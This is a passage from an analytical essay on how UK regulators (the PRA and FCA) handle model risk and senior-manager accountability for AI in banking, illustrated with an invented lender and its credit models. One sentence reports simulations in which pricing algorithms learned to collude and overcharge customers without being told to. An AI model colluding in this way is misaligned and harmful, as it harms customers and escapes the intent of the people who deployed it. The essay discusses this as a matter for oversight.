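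Some of the other expectations would have helped in 2020. Before using a model, a bank should test it on plausible future scenarios and work out the conditions under which it performs acceptably. The PRA adds that a bank should treat a model as riskier when applying it beyond the range of the data used to fit it, such as in a stressed economy.

When a model falls short, the bank may correct its output by hand, which the PRA calls a post-model adjustment. The invented lender could keep the model's prediction of 200 defaults, subtract an allowance for payment holidays, and report the figure with and without the allowance. It would have to record how it calculated the allowance and when it would stop applying it. Adjusting the output is safer than retraining the model on the first 50 defaults, because the lender can reverse the adjustment when the holidays end. The PRA also wants banks to consider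 whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean that the model needs rebuilding.

Models that update themselves are riskier here, because they could learn from the 50 defaults without anyone deciding that they should. Each monthly update might be too small to notice, but twelve together could produce a very different model. The PRA expects banks to retest such models when the changes over a period become material, by comparing the old and new versions with actual outcomes.

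For a vendor's model, a bank should make sure that someone has validated it to the bank's own standards, check that the supplier's data and assumptions suit the bank, and monitor the results using its own outcomes. Most firms in the 2026 survey said they relied on vendor assurances and contracts, which fall well short of this. SS1/23 applies to one firm at a time, so it doesn't deal with several banks buying the same model. The AI Consortium, a group of public and private experts that the Bank and the FCA set up in 2025, partly covers that issue, as its topics include reliance on a few model providers.

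### The October 2025 roundtable and after

By 2025 the PRA had reviewed how banks were applying SS1/23 to AI. It discussed the results with chief risk officers from 21 firms on 20 and 22 October, according to its notice *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

The Prudential Regulation Authority's slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), are blunter than SS1/23. The PRA told banks that they were not monitoring AI models often enough. Most of their policies tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's risk tier but set no numerical limits. The PRA said that six-monthly checks may be too infrequent for a model that updates itself. Some banks had also broken their own rules, for example by rating AI models as low in complexity when their policy required at least a medium rating. A wrong rating weakens later checks because the tier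 determines how closely a bank monitors the model.

The PRA also criticised the tests that banks run before they use a model. Banks often test a model on carefully cleaned data and then use it in messier conditions. Splitting one sample into training and test sets won't show that the sample is unrepresentative. Many standard tests assume stationarity, meaning patterns in the data stay the same over time, but Bholat had said in 2020 that financial markets lack it.

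Because an AI model can deteriorate very quickly, the PRA suggested that banks approve a fallback model in advance and, as a last resort, have a kill switch. It also suggested that they set numerical triggers for revalidation and keep a running total of small changes. It added that a simpler model may be better when AI brings only a limited gain.

The PRA goes too far on the slides when it describes declining performance as a consequence of poor testing during development. That is surely true of some models, but no developer in 2019 could have tested a model against payment holidays that nobody had yet announced. The Bank was more realistic in its 2021 post, where it said that nobody could have forecast the downturn from economic data or past predictors alone.

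In the slides, the PRA gives its "current thinking" and mostly asks banks to consider things, so the slides add no new requirements. It also doesn't say how many firms had each fault. Still, it based the slides on supervisory work, which makes them better evidence of what banks do than the firms' own survey answers.

The Prudential Regulation Authority has changed SS1/23 only slightly since then. In April 2026, its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that firms do not have to meet SS1/23's expectations to get a capital model approved. Firms with such approval must now also use SS1/23 when they assess the models behind their stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe downturn.

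Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods, both deputy governors of the Bank, wrote to ministers that month in *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026). They said the PRA, which Woods ran, had deliberately included factors relevant to AI in SS1/23 and intended to build on it during 2026, partly by drawing on good practice it had seen at firms. The regulators issued joint practices on AI that November, but Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes them as non-binding and concerned with cyber attacks.

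Firms seem fairly content with SS1/23. The Bank of England (2026) summarised three further roundtables from late 2025, at which several participants called it pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Several also said that current validation practices would not be sustainable with the spread of generative AI and of agentic systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They thought tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer practical, and wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead.

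Firms have an interest in saying so, because understanding a model is expensive. But the payment holiday example partly supports them, since only the outcomes revealed that fault. A model that summarises customers' complaints is harder to monitor, because it never gets a result as clear as whether a loan defaults. A bank would have to pay people to read a sample of the complaints and mark the summaries for as long as it used the model.

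## Who answers for what a model does?

Nobody can discipline a model, so people have to answer for its mistakes. In the March 2020 talk, Bholat listed four choices people still had to make: which algorithm to use, what it should predict, which inputs to include, and how to measure its performance. Any of these choices can cause harm. A lender that predicts missed payments in the first six months will favour different borrowers from one that predicts losses over the whole loan, even if both use the same algorithm and data.

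Bholat also expected supervisors to keep making the key decisions. He cited James Proudman, a senior PRA official, who spoke in 2018 of "cyborg supervision", in which people and machines work ever more closely together. Proudman expected the PRA's supervision to rest on human judgement for the foreseeable future, though supervisors might apply that judgement to new matters, such as how firms build models.

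Models can produce outcomes that nobody chose. Bholat mentioned simulations that the economist Giacomo Calzolari was going to present. In them, pricing algorithms learned to collude and overcharge customers without being instructed to. Still, people had given those algorithms a goal and let them set the prices.

People also have to choose λ, the weight on fairness if a lender builds it into a model's objective, as Bholat suggested. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 9,000 would repay a loan, including 1,000 seasonal workers such as fruit pickers. It can use either of two models:

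| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers wrongly refused | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
| Other applicants wrongly refused | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 560 of 8,000 (7%) |
| Loans to people who default | 230 | 250 |
| All mistakes | 800 (8%) | 900 (9%) |
| Gap between the two refusal rates | 12 points | 2 points |

If the lender minimises E + λU, where E is the percentage of mistakes and U is the gap, model A scores 8 + 12λ and model B scores 9 + 2λ. The scores are equal when λ is 0.1, so the lender should use model A below that value and model B above it.

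Model B wrongly refuses 80 fewer seasonal workers but 160 more of the other applicants, and it leads to 20 more bad loans. No calculation can show whether that is a good trade. A lender that picks the more accurate model without discussing the trade has set λ to zero, probably without anyone noticing.

### Innovation, governance and nervous executives

In their 2020 article on Covid, Bholat and colleagues reported that firms saw a widening gap between innovation and governance. This fits their finding that more banks had planned new applications than had raised the funding for them. The gap is only what firms perceived, though, and they may have meant different things by governance.

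Four years later, Bholat told Faculty that the main obstacle to AI was a lack of confidence among boards and executives. They may lack confidence because controls are poor, in which case better controls would solve both this problem and that of governance falling behind. Otherwise, it seems that executives need reassurance, while a bank whose governance has fallen behind should slow down or spend more on controls.

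In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale, who runs payments and digital finance at the FCA, suggested that firms were also adopting AI cautiously because UK rules make particular people accountable for it. "The buck stops with an individual," he said. This supports Bholat's description of executives, but if personal accountability makes them hesitate, some of their hesitation is an intended effect of the rules.

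### How the Senior Managers regime works

Geale was referring to the Senior Managers regime, which came into force for banks in 2016. During the financial crisis, regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible, partly because decisions had passed through so many committees. The regime has three main parts:

- **Named functions.** The most senior jobs, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of operations, are senior management functions. The regulators must approve a person before they take one on.
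- **Statements of responsibilities.** Each senior manager has a document that sets out what they answer for. The bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which should expose any gaps.
- **The duty to take reasonable steps.** A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement in that person's area, and the person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

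The regulator has to prove its case, so a senior manager is not automatically liable when something goes wrong and doesn't have to guarantee a good result.

Bholat did not mention the regime in the 2020 talk, even when discussing human judgement. Others linked it to AI, including Proudman in a June 2019 speech on governing AI. He told boards to stay focused on people's incentives and accountability. He argued that automation would change people's role without removing it, and that firms would have to work out how to allocate responsibilities under the regime.

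The Bank and the FCA then set up the AI Public-Private Forum, whose 21 members from industry and academia met for a year from October 2020. In the foreword to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022), Dave Ramsden of the Bank and Jessica Rusu of the FCA said a key question was how existing rules such as the Senior Managers regime might apply to AI. The members, who spoke only for themselves, thought that AI's capacity to make decisions on its own could have profound implications for accountability, but they still considered existing governance a good place to start. Two of Bholat's co-authors on the Covid article, Gharbawi and Thew, served in the forum's secretariat, but Bholat did not.

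### A model that refuses the wrong people

Suppose the invented lender launches model A in January. The model treats months without wages as a sign that someone has lost their job, so it refuses many seasonal workers who would have repaid. Complaints start in March. The head of lending receives a report on them in April but does nothing until October.

The FCA would first have to show that the lender broke a requirement. A bank may turn down business, so a wrong refusal doesn't by itself break a rule. The FCA might argue that the lender's controls were inadequate, or that it failed to monitor outcomes as required by the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If the model had disadvantaged people of one sex or ethnicity, equality law could also apply.

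Next, the FCA would use the statements of responsibilities to find the person responsible. Geale told MPs that this could be the head of the business unit, which here would most likely mean the head of lending. If a broken feed of wage data had caused the fault, the head of operations might have to answer for it. If nobody independent had tested the model, the FCA would ask whether the head of lending had ignored the bank's validation rules or the bank had lacked proper ones.

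Finally, the FCA would ask what the head of lending did. The flaw may have been hard to foresee in January, and a sensible test before launch could be a sufficient defence for the first few months. That defence fails from April, because the duty covers stopping a breach as well as preventing one, and the head of lending could have paused the model or sent seasonal workers' applications to an underwriter.

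Ordinary monitoring would not have caught this flaw, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. The lender's figures might even look excellent. The head of lending would have had to look for it, for example by asking underwriters to reassess a random sample of refusals.

### One executive for AI?

The regulators could create a new senior management function for AI to make clear who is responsible. That has some appeal, because most firms in the 2024 survey named at least three people or bodies as accountable for a particular use of AI, and each may assume that another is checking.

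In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), a joint discussion paper, the Bank of England and the FCA sought views on how their rules might need to change. One idea was to give a senior manager a specific responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought this would not help and that existing structures were sufficient, according to the regulators' October 2023 feedback statement. Several wanted guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) recalled that many respondents had seen no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, and that live guidance or examples of best practice had seemed useful. The firms' objection is reasonable, although they have an obvious interest in avoiding new duties for their executives. An executive for AI would know little about lending to seasonal workers, and the head of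 lending could blame that executive for every bad refusal. The firm would also have to decide which models count as AI, even though using logistic regression can also lead it to refuse the wrong people.

In SS1/23, the PRA expects a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its overall management of model risk, whether or not the models use AI. The people who own, build and use each model remain responsible for it. In the example, one executive would answer for whether the bank has independent validators and listens to them, and the head of lending would answer for launching model A. This seems better than a single executive for AI, because it separates running the checks from deciding to lend. But SS1/23 covers only some banks, and many other lenders have no such executive.

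Geale also doubted that AI needed a new function. His view has prevailed so far, though MPs weren't satisfied that executives knew what they had to do under the existing ones.

### The Treasury Committee and the regulators

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulation, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The Committee concluded that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on the level of accountability and assurance expected of senior managers.

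Financial Institutions News's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reported that all three rejected the criticism. Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April, pointing to SS1/23 and to the PRA's decision to make AI one of its supervisory priorities for the year. She did not discuss the Senior Managers regime, understandably, since the Committee had addressed that recommendation to the FCA. The FCA cited its 2024 *AI Update*, which explains how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). That was a rather weak answer, because firms had had the document for some time and were still asking what the rules meant in practice.

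The Committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would let the regulators directly oversee their services to the financial system. Breeden wrote that the Treasury had not yet designated any and was still gathering evidence. Designation would fill a gap in accountability, because the Senior Managers regime covers the executive who buys a model but not the engineers who built it.

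The FCA had meanwhile commissioned a review of AI in retail finance from Sheldon Mills, who had been the FCA's first co-chair of the AI Public-Private Forum. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review, published in the summer, found the current framework a strong foundation but said the Senior Managers regime would come under increasing pressure as AI moved from assisting people to acting for them. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, expected in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that the regime would stay as it was, with some clarification about autonomous AI.

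In a separate reform, the Treasury and both regulators proposed in July 2025 to reduce the regime's paperwork, for example by giving firms more time to seek approval for someone covering a senior job. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps, so they would not change the outcome for the head of lending.

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026, well before the Committee's deadline. It gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision and from firms' tests of AI. Governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The lawyers advised firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to expect closer supervision.

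David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. An executive can usefully learn from an example whether somebody else's approach was good or bad, but not how much checking is enough. In November the FCA added a page of expectations for AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarised the page as a reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

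Enforcement may settle questions that examples cannot. In October 2025, Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its managers did not understand its AI well enough. Lawyers have since warned that the FCA is preparing to act on failings it has found in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

### Reasonable steps and opaque models

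It is unclear whether an executive can take reasonable steps over a model that nobody can fully explain. At the 2025 Treasury Committee hearing, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, agreed that nobody fully understands such models, but said a firm's understanding has to be "almost full" when the risk is material. Taken literally, that would rule out using the most complex models for the biggest decisions. Hall's solution was to control the model from outside, with limits on what it can do, checks for surprising results, comparisons with a simplified version and a kill switch.

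Geale sounded stricter. He told MPs that "I did not understand it" is no defence, because executives should understand what they are deploying, "or you should understand what you are seeking to achieve". The second option is much easier to satisfy. The head of lending can't follow hundreds of decision trees, but can understand that the lender wants to approve people who will repay, and can ask whether it is doing so for every kind of worker.

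Geale said the FCA had already taken enforcement action against a high-cost, short-term lender that did not adequately understand its algorithm and was getting poor outcomes. He named neither the firm nor any executive. The case shows that a firm can face enforcement action even if it doesn't understand its algorithm, but it doesn't establish how much an individual has to know.

Banks have before now relied on models they did not understand. Chris Coghlan, an MP on the Committee, told the same hearing that in 2007 he had audited an investment bank's models of complex mortgage securities without knowing what was in them. He was fairly sure that nobody at the bank had known either, except possibly the mathematicians who built them. The bank could presumably still have shown a regulator a completed audit, which would have looked like a reasonable step.

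Hall replied that the securities had looked safe because the models assumed that mortgages in different places would rarely default together. But they did default together, and the firms that lost heavily had got that assumption wrong and had not realised how much depended on it.

This suggests that an executive needs to know at least which of a model's assumptions would cause serious harm if they were wrong, even without knowing how the model reaches each decision. Testing can often reveal these assumptions without a full explanation of the model. The lender's staff could take 1,000 real applications, move each applicant's income into six months of the year while keeping the annual total the same, and count how many approvals turn into refusals. If 300 did, the head of lending would know that the model depends heavily on regular wages, even if nobody could say exactly why.

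If the staff can't find out even that much, the reasonable step is to use a simpler model or leave the decision to an underwriter. The duty can therefore still be met when a model is opaque, but the decision to launch it becomes the most important step, because an executive who approves a model without knowing where it is likely to fail has little defence later.

Hindsight is a harder problem, because the need to check seasonal workers seems obvious only once the refusals have come to light. Dividing applicants by 20 characteristics, each with five categories, gives 100 groups, and pairs of characteristics give another 4,750. Nobody can investigate them all, and chance alone will make some look badly treated. The head of lending has to choose which groups to check, and a regulator should judge that choice by what the bank could have known in January. A dated note of which groups the bank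 checked, and why it left out the others, would probably protect an executive better than a chart of Shapley values.
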